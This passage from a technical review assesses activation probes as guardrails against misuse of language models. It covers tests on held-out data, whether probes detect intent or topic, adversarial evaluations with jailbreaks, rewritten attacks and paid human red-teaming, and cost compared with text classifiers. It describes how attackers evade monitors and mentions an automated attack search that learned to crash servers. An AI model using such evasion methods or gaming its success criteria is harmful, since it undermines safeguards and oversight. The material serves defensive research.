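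Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, and none closed the gap. One remedy, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21 points but lowered it on the agent attacks by 34, for a small overall loss. Some of the directions that identify the dataset apparently also help the probe detect attacks. Deleting 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts barely changed the AUROC, so Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap.

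Changing the input helped somewhat more. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended a short instruction to the user's message telling the model to classify it, read the activations at the end of that instruction, and then discarded the instruction so that it couldn't affect the answer. On datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. Asking the model to sort messages into meaningless classes called A and B worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", except at strict thresholds, where naming the real classes helped.

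Leaving whole datasets out of training is becoming a standard second test. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typos affect probes, uses it alongside a random split of 29 datasets. Its probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 on the random split. The result of the leave-out test depends on which datasets the developer collects. If several were made with the same method, leaving out one still leaves similar data in the training set.

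### Changing the length, the number of turns and the product

A left-out dataset differs from the training data in many ways at once, so a bad result doesn't tell the developer what went wrong. Kramár and colleagues changed specific features of the input in their tests of cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- **Product and subject.** Ordinary training prompts included traffic from one Google product, and the validation and test prompts came from another. The validation prompts had nothing to do with coding, while the test prompts were all about coding. The researchers therefore set the threshold on a different kind of traffic from the kind they tested.
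- **Resemblance to attacks.** The test included new expert-selected hard negatives, such as requests to review code for vulnerabilities.
- **Number of turns.** It also included new synthetic conversations, some of which turned into attacks while others stayed harmless.
- **Length.** The researchers took short coding requests and surrounded them with public code until most prompts were close to a million tokens long. They placed attacks at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The validation data contained no long prompts.

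Long prompts built from short ones can easily repeat the training data. The researchers removed 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because they contained a request that also appeared in the short training prompts.

The table shows the share of benign prompts each probe flagged and the share of attacks it missed. Except in the last row, the probes were trained only on shorter prompts.

| Probe | Ordinary flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Long benign flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
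|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 8.20% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 63.32% | 99.13% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 75.41% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 5.41% | 1.73% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 10.07% | 3.28% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 35.91% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 6.04% | 9.84% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 20.85% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.37% | 6.56% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 32.05% | 4.76% |
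| Rolling means (selected) | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 26.25% | 3.03% |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 0.6% | 7.04% | 4.92% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 29.34% | 1.34% |

Results on short prompts were a poor guide to results on long ones. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks, somewhat more than the selected probe, but 99.13% of long ones. It flagged only 0.5% of long benign prompts, so a test that measured only false positives would not have revealed this failure.

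MultiMax with 20 heads had the opposite fault. It caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of long benign prompts. The same design with ten heads flagged 7.76% of them. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because results for this family of designs varied greatly between random seeds.

The selected probe did much better on long prompts, missing 3.03% of attacks and flagging 1.23% of benign prompts. If 100 of a million long prompts were attacks, it would catch 97 of them and raise about 12,300 false alarms, or 127 for each attack caught. The same calculation for ordinary short prompts gives 77 false alarms for each attack caught.

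Multi-turn conversations remained difficult for the selected probe, which flagged 11.48% of the harmless ones and missed 26.25% of the attacks, perhaps because its training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks. The false-positive percentages reported for these conversations fit a test set of 61 harmless ones. If so, 11.48% represents seven false alarms, and the true rate could be from about 5% to 22%.

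Training on long prompts also works. It cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, so the design could handle long prompts once it had examples. This training takes 22 times the computing resources because the activations don't fit in the chips' memory and the system has to keep loading them in batches. The extra work is done once for each probe, not for each request, so it may be reasonable for the final version of a guardrail, but it is much less practical in an automated search like AlphaEvolve's. The gain over the selected probe was also small. On the researchers' weighted measure, the attention probe trained on long prompts had an error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe.

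These results probably overstate the probe's performance somewhat. Kramár and colleagues chose it after comparing designs on the test data, so that data no longer gives an independent estimate of how well it works. Real long prompts also include contracts, transcripts and months of chat, which may affect a probe differently from a coding request attached to public code.

### From synthetic training data to real conversations

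A developer may have no labelled traffic before launch. To test probes in that situation, McKenzie and colleagues trained them only on messages written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records, mental health posts and conversations with an AI assistant. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, but detection was poor at a strict threshold (the 43% figure comes from the same tests).

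In the first synthetic data, GPT-4o signalled high stakes with the same few words, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write messages about each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words a text contains, to find and remove examples whose labels were obvious from a few words. The probe still relied on some individual words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

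Two choices made the test easier than real traffic. The researchers removed ambiguous conversations from the test data. They also used GPT-4o to label both the training and the test examples, so the probe may partly have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than whether the stakes were high. Human labels on a sample mostly matched GPT-4o's.

Adding a little data from the setting where the probe will be deployed helped considerably. When McKenzie and colleagues added as few as 32 examples from a dataset's development portion, the AUROC on that kind of data rose, and larger samples raised it further. Keeping the synthetic data still helped when they had 256 real examples. The probe can't have made these gains simply by recognising the dataset, because half of the added examples were high-stakes and half were not.

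In misuse detection, an operator would struggle to find the harmful half of those 32 examples. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, 16 real attacks are spread over about 160,000 requests. Benign examples are much easier to get, since most of a new guardrail's alarms will be false, and each one a reviewer clears is a hard negative from real traffic. A sample of 32 can improve a probe's ranking but is far too small to set a strict threshold.

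### Intent, topic or style

Researchers disagree about why probes fail on new data. Some argue that probes detect harmful intent but need better training, while others argue that they mostly detect dangerous topics, alarming words or the style of a particular dataset. The answer matters to operators because it affects which users get false alarms: a probe that detects topics would flag a malware analyst almost as often as a malware author.

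"Intent" can mean the action a request asks for or the user's real purpose. No detector can reliably identify a purpose that the text doesn't reveal, so the dispute is about the requested action.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes learn surface patterns. They trained each probe on one harmful and one benign dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on a random split of that data, but a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught only 29% of requests in HarmBench, a different harmful dataset. Classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the random split.

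Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded the same requests, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful dataset, which predicted the label very well because each label had only one source and there were no hard negatives. Many earlier studies also used such data, and the experiment does not show what a probe could learn from better data.

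By contrast, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) argues that harmful intent can be recovered from a model's activations. It reports that in each of 12 models, a single direction fitted on only 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts separates the two, and that it also works on three harm benchmarks left out of the fitting. The direction works even in models modified to stop refusing, so the probe is not just detecting an upcoming refusal. However, using the last token's activation and using the maximum over all tokens gave nearly perpendicular directions, so there may be no single "intent" feature. Success on new harmful requests is also weak evidence that the probe detects intent, because a detector of dangerous topics would recognise many of them too.

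A better test pairs harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built 450 such pairs, with legitimate requests such as analysing malware during an authorised investigation. He trained probes to distinguish AdvBench's harmful requests from everyday instructions, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests like AdvBench's. The table shows the results on his main set of 70 pairs and on XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

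| Model | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate same-topic requests blocked | XSTest prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (modified to refuse less) | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 3 of 250 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (modified to refuse less) | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 1 of 250 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 250 |

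These probes blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests in the pairs, but a developer who checked them only on XSTest would have concluded that they almost never block such requests.

The probes' scores did partly reflect the requested action, since the harmful request scored higher than its legitimate partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores varied so much between pairs that a legitimate request on one topic could score higher than a harmful request on another, and no single threshold worked well. When Schwarz reset the thresholds using some of the pairs, the average of the two error rates on the remaining pairs was still 23% to 33%. Other types of classifier trained on the same ordinary data blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

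Different training data helped much more. Probes that Schwarz trained on the pairs reached an AUROC of 0.98 or higher on pairs left out of training, and 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of pairs. The activations therefore contain enough information to distinguish most harmful requests from legitimate ones. The wording alone may also be enough, since a classifier that counted words and two-word phrases reached 0.955 when trained the same way. Language models wrote the pairs and Schwarz alone labelled them, so differences in wording between the two kinds of request may remain.

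The Gemini results also suggest that probes detect more than topics. The selected probe flagged 91.42% of short attacks and 6.71% of hard negatives, whereas a probe that detected only cybersecurity talk would flag both at about the same rate. However, its training data included both kinds of example, drawn from the same expert collections as the test data, so the probe may have benefited from differences in how the experts phrased them. Training the probe without one expert's examples and then testing it on them would show how much this matters.

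Context is harder for a probe to use than the wording of a request. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested probes that classify whether a described case breaks a written rule. Keeping personal data for 400 days violates a rule requiring deletion within 90 days, but it might not violate a different rule. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.952 with the correct rule in the text and 0.955 with no rule. A direction that separates good from bad film reviews reached 0.914 on the same task, so much of the score may reflect how negative the description sounds.

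They then built 200 sets, each with two rules and two cases, in which each case breaks one rule and complies with the other. Neither the rule nor the case predicts the answer by itself. Their standard probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54, close to chance, and the best probe trained on these sets scored 0.67. A language model that reasoned step by step scored 0.85 on a sample of the sets, so the task is solvable.

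In the same study, Sadhu and colleagues left out each of 11 collections of compliance and safety data in turn. The mean AUROC was 0.728, the same as for a bag-of-words classifier. Using a threshold carried over from other domains raised false positive rates to between 77% and 94%.

A probe that ignores written rules may also ignore a statement in the system prompt that the user is authorised. Authorisation works much like a rule, because a request for exploit code may be acceptable from a company testing its own systems and unacceptable from anyone else. However, these experiments used fairly small models, and judging compliance with a rule is different from detecting misuse. Operators should test whether a probe takes account of such a statement before relying on it to prevent false alarms.

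The evidence suggests that a probe trained on attacks and everyday requests learns mostly topic and style, and to a lesser extent the requested action. A probe trained on harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic can separate many of them, though nobody has shown that it does so without relying on wording. Developers therefore can't assume that a probe detects intent, and they have to measure how often it flags legitimate work on dangerous subjects.

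### A short test protocol

1. **Set aside whole sources before training.** Hold out at least one complete source of benign requests and one of harmful requests. Remove near-duplicates, including long prompts built around a short training request.
2. **Train a bag-of-words classifier on the same data.** If it matches the probe on the held-out sources, the test gives no evidence that the probe detects more than vocabulary.
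3. **Fix the threshold on validation data and leave it there.** Report the false positive rate and the detection rate for each source separately, with the number of examples.
4. **Change one feature at a time.** Put the same benign and harmful requests into longer prompts, into conversations with more turns and into each product that will use the guardrail.
5. **Have experts write matched pairs.** Each pair needs a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic, from writers whose work is not in the training data. About 300 independent pairs with no false alarm would support a rate below 1% for such requests.
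6. **Run the probe on live traffic without acting on its scores.** Label a sample of the alarms and of the requests that it let through, add some of them to the training data, and test the new probe on later traffic.
7. **Keep one test set unopened until the design is final.** If its results lead to any change, collect a new set before publishing an error rate.

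## Testing against deliberate evasion

An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again, so the share of ordinary harmful requests that a guardrail misses is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed. Developers need separate tests in which someone tries to get past the guardrail.

### What an adversarial test must state

A claim that a guardrail stopped 98% of attacks means little unless readers also know what information the attackers had, what they could change, how much effort they spent, what counted as a successful attack, and how many benign requests the guardrail flagged at the same setting.

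*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker used a monitor's scores or decisions to create or select it. Some adaptive attackers can query the deployed monitor, while others know only how it works and practise on a copy. A non-adaptive attacker may still learn from the model's own refusals. Access to the model matters too. Researchers have shown that an attacker with enough access can evade monitors that read activations, a weakness that Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) note in *When Do Model Internals Help?*

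Testers' effort includes their hours, number of attempts, skill, pay and use of automated tools. A guardrail that withstands an afternoon of testing by volunteers may not withstand a month of testing by specialists.

A loose definition of a successful attack can distort the result in either direction. Kramár and colleagues count an attack only if it passes the monitor and the model's answer is at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. The second condition excludes prompts that pass because the disguise removed the harmful request. In early runs, the researchers counted a missing response as a success, so their automated search for attacks learned to crash the servers.

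The quality of the answer also matters, since evading a guardrail can make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly under normal conditions, but only 32% and 49% under two attacks that had worked against an earlier guardrail.

Tests of a guardrail against attacks must include its false positive rate, because a guardrail that refuses everything stops every attack. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test in which a probe on a Llama model stopped 100% of attacks and 100% of benign requests. Developers should report the false positive rate they measured, not the one they aimed for. Guan and colleagues set thresholds for four probes to flag 1% of safe responses, but the probes flagged 2.5% to 6.8% of safe responses in the test data.

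### Known jailbreaks and rewritten prompts on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack classifiers on two kinds of disguised attack. They applied publicly known jailbreaks to the harmful prompts in their test set, producing 17,108 prompts. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks to avoid detection, producing 431. The table shows the share of benign prompts each classifier flagged and the share of attacks it missed. The two Gemini models worked as text classifiers, with instructions to look for misuse.

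| Classifier | Ordinary flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Long benign flagged | Undisguised attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling means (selected probe) | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Rolling means, with MultiMax scoring in use | 0.5% | 12.75% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.37% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
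| Attention, with MultiMax scoring in use | 1.88% | 17.45% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.8% | 3.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same miss rate on undisguised attacks. On known jailbreaks, the probe's miss rate was about a quarter of Flash's and lower than its own rate on undisguised attacks. On rewritten attacks, the probe's miss rate was twice Flash's. A developer who tested only known jailbreaks would have wrongly concluded that the probe withstands new attacks better than Flash. The 17,108 jailbreak prompts are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent prompts would be, because they apply one list of jailbreaks to the same set of requests.

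The probe flagged more ordinary prompts than Flash, which flagged only 0.3%. Raising the probe's threshold to match that rate would probably have made it miss even more rewritten attacks. But Flash flagged twice as many hard negatives as the probe, so security professionals would get more false alarms from Flash.

Some probes did better on rewritten attacks. With MultiMax scoring, the selected design came close to Flash on rewritten attacks and hard negatives, but Kramár and colleagues rejected this version because its results were much less certain. The attention probe with MultiMax scoring missed 3.94% of rewritten attacks but flagged 44% of long benign prompts, which would make it unusable for a service that accepts long documents.

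The rewritten prompts represent a fairly weak attacker, because each is a single attempt. Kramár and colleagues first gave the attacking model up to ten turns and told it after each one whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. This worked no better than ten separate first attempts. They then used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. If every request had a 26% chance and attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed $1 - 0.74^{10}$, or 95%, of the time. The true figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others, but a persistent attacker will still succeed much more often than 26% of the time.

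Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite research arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. They see probes as a supplement to other defences, including measures that apply to a user and not just to a single prompt.

### Anthropic's human red-teaming

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack the probe-based cascade protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants could query the protected model and received sample questions and the grading criteria. They could earn up to about $35,000 for finding one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

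An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A strategy that worked on more than five of the eight questions was a high-risk vulnerability. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, defined here as a strategy that works on all eight questions.

The number of successes depends on how success is defined. In an earlier test of a prototype, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten forbidden questions in detail. The later test would have had no successes if it had counted only strategies that worked on every question.

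Cunningham and colleagues describe the probe-based system as the most robust of the four they tested, because it had the fewest high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt. The earlier two-stage system, which used only text classifiers, had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, the number expected in 198,000 attempts is

$$\lambda = 198{,}000 \times \frac{5}{569{,}000} \approx 1.74$$

If finds occur independently, the chance of at most one find is $e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$, or 48%. A system no better than its predecessor would therefore do this well about half the time. The table gives the same calculation for each earlier system.

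| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Expected in 198,000 attempts | Chance of one or none | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 3.7 | 12% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 48% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 1.7 | 48% | 0.036% |
| Probe-based cascade | 198,000 | 1 | | | 0.050% |

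The test was too small to show an improvement over the two-stage system. Even if participants had found nothing, there would have been an 18% chance of that result at the two-stage system's rate of finds. Anthropic would have needed about 340,000 attempts without a find to lower that chance to 5%. The evidence is weaker still because the earlier rate is based on only five finds, and because one person may use hundreds of attempts to develop a single idea.

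The time needed to find the vulnerability doesn't settle the question either. The single discovery took 30 hours, longer than the quickest discovery against any other system. But the quickest of five discoveries will usually come sooner than a single one, and discoveries against the two-stage system took 33 hours on average.

The probe-based system also refused more production traffic, 0.050% compared with 0.036% for the two-stage system, or about 140 more requests per million. The two-stage system protected a different model, Claude Opus 4. Any real improvement could therefore come partly from stricter refusals or from the model's own training.

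The results are consistent with the new system being as robust as the two-stage one while using about an eighth of the compute, but also with its vulnerability rate being three times as high. The 95% confidence interval for one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts extends to about 0.028 per thousand, compared with 0.009 for the two-stage system.

Whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who is looking. Participants in the reward programme found none against the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also found that software bugs around a classifier can let attacks through even when the classifier works. Adversarial tests should therefore use the complete system as deployed, although testers then can't tell from the result how much the probe contributed.

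### Are probes harder to fool than text classifiers?

In 2024, *Activation Monitoring* reported that activation monitors withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers at every level of access. When Anthropic introduced its probe-based system, it similarly argued that an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. The accompanying paper doesn't test this claim directly. Its human attackers faced the whole system, and its test of the probe alone used recorded attacks, so the attackers could not react to the probe.

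Later results support the narrower claim that some probes detect known attacks better than some text classifiers do. The selected Gemini probe had this advantage but lost it on rewritten prompts. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, a probe on a Llama model caught every attack of two kinds, but only 65% of attacks chosen for their low probe scores.

One argument for probes is that activations contain evidence an attacker can't easily remove from the text. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much a monitor gains from the activations that produced a model's answer. Their monitors predicted whether a hint or a hidden instruction had changed the answer. Some used the original activations, while others used the same model's activations on an altered version of the conversation, such as a paraphrase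 or a reformatted copy.

Monitors that used the original activations did best on all four models, but they beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. The advantage was larger where paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour. So the original computation contains some extra evidence, though usually not much. Oldfield and colleagues did not test their monitors against attackers, so their result weakens one argument for the 2024 claim but does not refute the claim. An operator who wants to rely on a probe's resistance to evasion has to test the probe against people who can react to its decisions.

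### How tightening after an attack raises false positives

After a successful attack, an operator can lower the threshold or retrain the detector. Kramár and colleagues tried two sets of error weights, which give a rough idea of how much a lower threshold would increase false positives. With the higher weight on misses, the rolling-means design's miss rate fell by 27 percentage points on rewritten attacks and from 7.67% to 2.41% on known jailbreaks, but its false positive rates on ordinary prompts and hard negatives more than tripled.

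If 100 of 1,000,000 requests were rewritten attacks, tightening the guardrail this way would catch 27 more of them and add about 4,900 false alarms, or 180 for each extra attack caught. For attacks that weren't rewritten, it was about 600 false alarms for each extra attack caught. Tightening catches more of the rewritten attacks because more of them had escaped at the old setting.

This calculation assumes that attackers keep sending the same prompts. Adaptive attackers will look for prompts that pass the new threshold, while benign users will keep getting the extra refusals. If attackers get half of the newly blocked attacks through again, the number of false alarms for each extra attack caught doubles to about 360. If they get all of them through, the tighter threshold adds only false alarms. Operators should therefore repeat the adversarial test after tightening, and also check whether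 earlier restrictions still stop any attacks.

Retraining on the new attack can be more selective, but the detector may learn to flag benign requests that resemble the attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocked a reported bypass in over 99% of cases but flagged more benign coding and debugging requests. That classifier might not read activations. Including benign look-alikes in the training data, as Kale and Vishwanath did, may limit these false positives.

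An operator can also set a safety margin, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, so that the guardrail blocks some harmless material close to the harmful material. This produces more false positives, but an attacker who gets slightly past the guardrail may then reach only the harmless material in the margin.

Some bypasses do too little harm to justify tightening a guardrail and causing more false alarms for legitimate users. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks considers how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique supports, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can find it. A bypass that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest rating, even if it is widely known.

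## Probes against text classifiers, and the two combined

A text classifier can do the same job as a probe, and a large one often catches more harmful requests at a strict threshold. A probe takes far less compute, so developers have combined the two in cascades. Anthropic's cascade is the best documented.

### Accuracy at the same false positive rate

A fair comparison of classifiers uses the same false positive rate for each. McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with language models prompted or fine-tuned to spot high-stakes conversations. To get an adjustable score from a prompted model, they compared the probabilities it gave to two continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes.

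At a false positive rate of 1%, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B caught about 55% of high-stakes conversations, and the best probe caught 43%. The probe read the activations of the same model, so running that model a second time with a suitable prompt caught about 12 percentage points more. If 100 of 1,000,000 conversations were high-stakes, the prompted model would raise about 180 false alarms for each high-stakes conversation it caught, and the probe about 230.

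A prompted model with 8 billion parameters also beat the probe at this threshold, while a fine-tuned one with 12 billion did worse than the probe, so size alone did not decide the ranking. Adding 256 labelled examples from the target data to the probe's training raised its mean AUROC from 0.91 to over 0.97, which McKenzie and colleagues note is higher than that of any text-based monitor they tried. But they did not fine-tune the text-based monitors on the same examples, which might have improved those monitors as much.

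Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller gap. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and tested it on recorded jailbreak attempts. Their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 stopped more attacks than a very small text classifier and nearly as many as one about three times that size, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The refusal rates were equal only on WildChat's mix of conversations. The probe flagged more benign scientific requests, but the researchers do not say how many more.

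An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Fine-tuning a copy of the model's final layer worked better and beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. This takes more compute than a linear probe but reuses most of the model's computation.

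Kramár and colleagues did not compare their classifiers at equal false positive rates, but some of their results allow a rough comparison. With the lower weight on misses, the rolling-means probe flagged about as many ordinary prompts as the two Gemini models did when prompted to look for cyberattacks.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.25% | 0.20% |
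| Hard negatives flagged | 2.0% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Long attacks missed | 10.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 39.4% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.6% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

Flash missed about half as many short attacks as the probe and far fewer rewritten ones, but it flagged seven times as many hard negatives. Of the roughly 149 hard negatives in the test set, Flash flagged about 21 and the probe about three. A service with many security professionals among its users might reasonably prefer the probe.

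The result also depends on which benign prompts are used for matching. With the higher weight on misses, the probe flagged 6.7% of hard negatives, the same as Pro, and missed 8.6% of short attacks, compared with 16.0% for Pro. But it also flagged more than three times as many ordinary prompts as Pro did.

Text classifiers can be just as sensitive to the choice of safe prompts used to measure false positives. In a benchmark in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, the text classifier ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests when it could flag 1% of everyday instructions, but only 15% to 31% when it could flag 1% of XSTest's alarming but safe prompts. Another text classifier, WildGuard, caught at least 97.5% in both cases.

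### Different attacks favour different classifiers

Fomin compared a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with three text-based guards. Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter classifier from Meta, screens for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model also from Meta, screens for harmful content. The third guard is Llama 3.1 8B itself, which Fomin asked to label each prompt safe or unsafe.

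At its default threshold, the probe flagged 6.8% of benign prompts, while the three guards flagged 0.4%, 3.0% and 4.4%. Some of the probe's apparent advantage at that threshold therefore came from flagging more prompts overall. In an appendix, Fomin resets the probe's threshold to match each guard's false-positive rate in turn. The table shows the share of each kind of attack caught. Prompt Guard and Llama Guard have no result for attacks on agents because they cannot process descriptions of an agent's tools.

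| Classifier | Benign flagged | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction | Attacks on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | – |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% | 24.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | – |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% | 21.5% |
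| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% | 94.5% |

At a 3% false positive rate, the probe caught about twice as many jailbreaks and indirect injections as Llama Guard, but a third fewer plainly harmful requests. At 0.4%, the only one of these rates a large service might tolerate, it did worse than Prompt Guard on three of the four kinds of attack that both could classify. Probes did better on indirect attacks at 3% and 4.4% but not at 0.4%, so Fomin's summary is too broad in stating that they do better at matched rates.

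Fomin tested the probe only on datasets left out of its training, whereas the text guards may have trained on similar prompts, which would favor the guards. But he matched the rates using the benign test prompts themselves, which would favor the probe, and an operator can't do that before the traffic arrives.

The wording of a prompt can change a prompted model's results more than the choice between a probe and a text classifier. Fomin tried four prompts on a smaller set of injections and benign texts, and the same Llama model caught between 11% and 93% of the injections, depending on the prompt. The prompt that caught 93% told the model to act as a security analyst, but it also led the model to flag 18.9% of benign texts. The best usable prompt caught 46% of injections and flagged 3.5% of benign texts, while the probe caught 68% and flagged 3.4%. Because each prompt produces only yes-or-no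 answers, it gives a single balance between missed injections and false positives, which the operator can't adjust as finely as with a probe's threshold. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for Gemini and found none that reduced both kinds of error.

Mishra and colleagues compared guardrails with the models' own refusals. On reworded prompts, the models refused a median of 32% of harmful requests and 4.5% of harmless ones. At a matched false alarm rate, Latent Guard, a published monitor that reads activations, caught 23% of the harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 caught 17 percentage points more. Mishra and colleagues also trained linear probes on activations and simple classifiers on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. The two caught almost the same share of harmful prompts when trained on 2,000 examples of each class, with the probe reading one of the two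 token positions tested.

Across these studies, reading activations does not make a classifier reliably more accurate. The stronger argument for probes is their cost.

### Compute

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. If it reads all $L$ layers of a model whose activations contain $d$ numbers, it needs $2Ld$ operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation:

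$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

A language model with $N$ parameters needs roughly $2N$ operations per token, so a small text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many as the probe.

McKenzie and colleagues report a larger ratio, about a million, because their probe reads only one layer. An activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe on one layer needs about 16,000 operations per token, while a classifier with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion.

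Both ratios leave out the compute needed to produce the activations, since the monitored model produces them anyway. This omission is wrong for an operator who buys access to someone else's model and can't see its activations. Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside the closed one and applying the probe to the smaller model's activations. The smaller model then has to process every token, which removes most of the compute saving over a text classifier of the same size.

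### Delay

How long a user waits depends on when the check runs as well as how much compute it uses. Even a fast check adds a delay if the operator holds the response until it finishes, while a slow one may go unnoticed if it runs as the model generates text. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues publish delays in milliseconds for their production systems. The available measurements are from research set-ups with different hardware and software, so they give only a rough idea of the delay in production.

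A probe can score a prompt as soon as the model has read it, before the model generates its first token. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, the probe added 4 milliseconds, while text classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90. The same probe took 26 milliseconds when it could not share the model's computation. *Kelp* (2025), which also reuses the model's activations, added 1.3 milliseconds to the first token after a 1,000-token prompt. *ADTGuard* (2026), a more elaborate streaming monitor, raised the wait for the first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds on an 8-billion-parameter model. An operator can shorten the wait for a text classifier by running it while the model reads the prompt, so the user waits only for the slower of the two.

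**While the model writes.** A monitor that checks every token has to keep up with the model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{r}{g}$$

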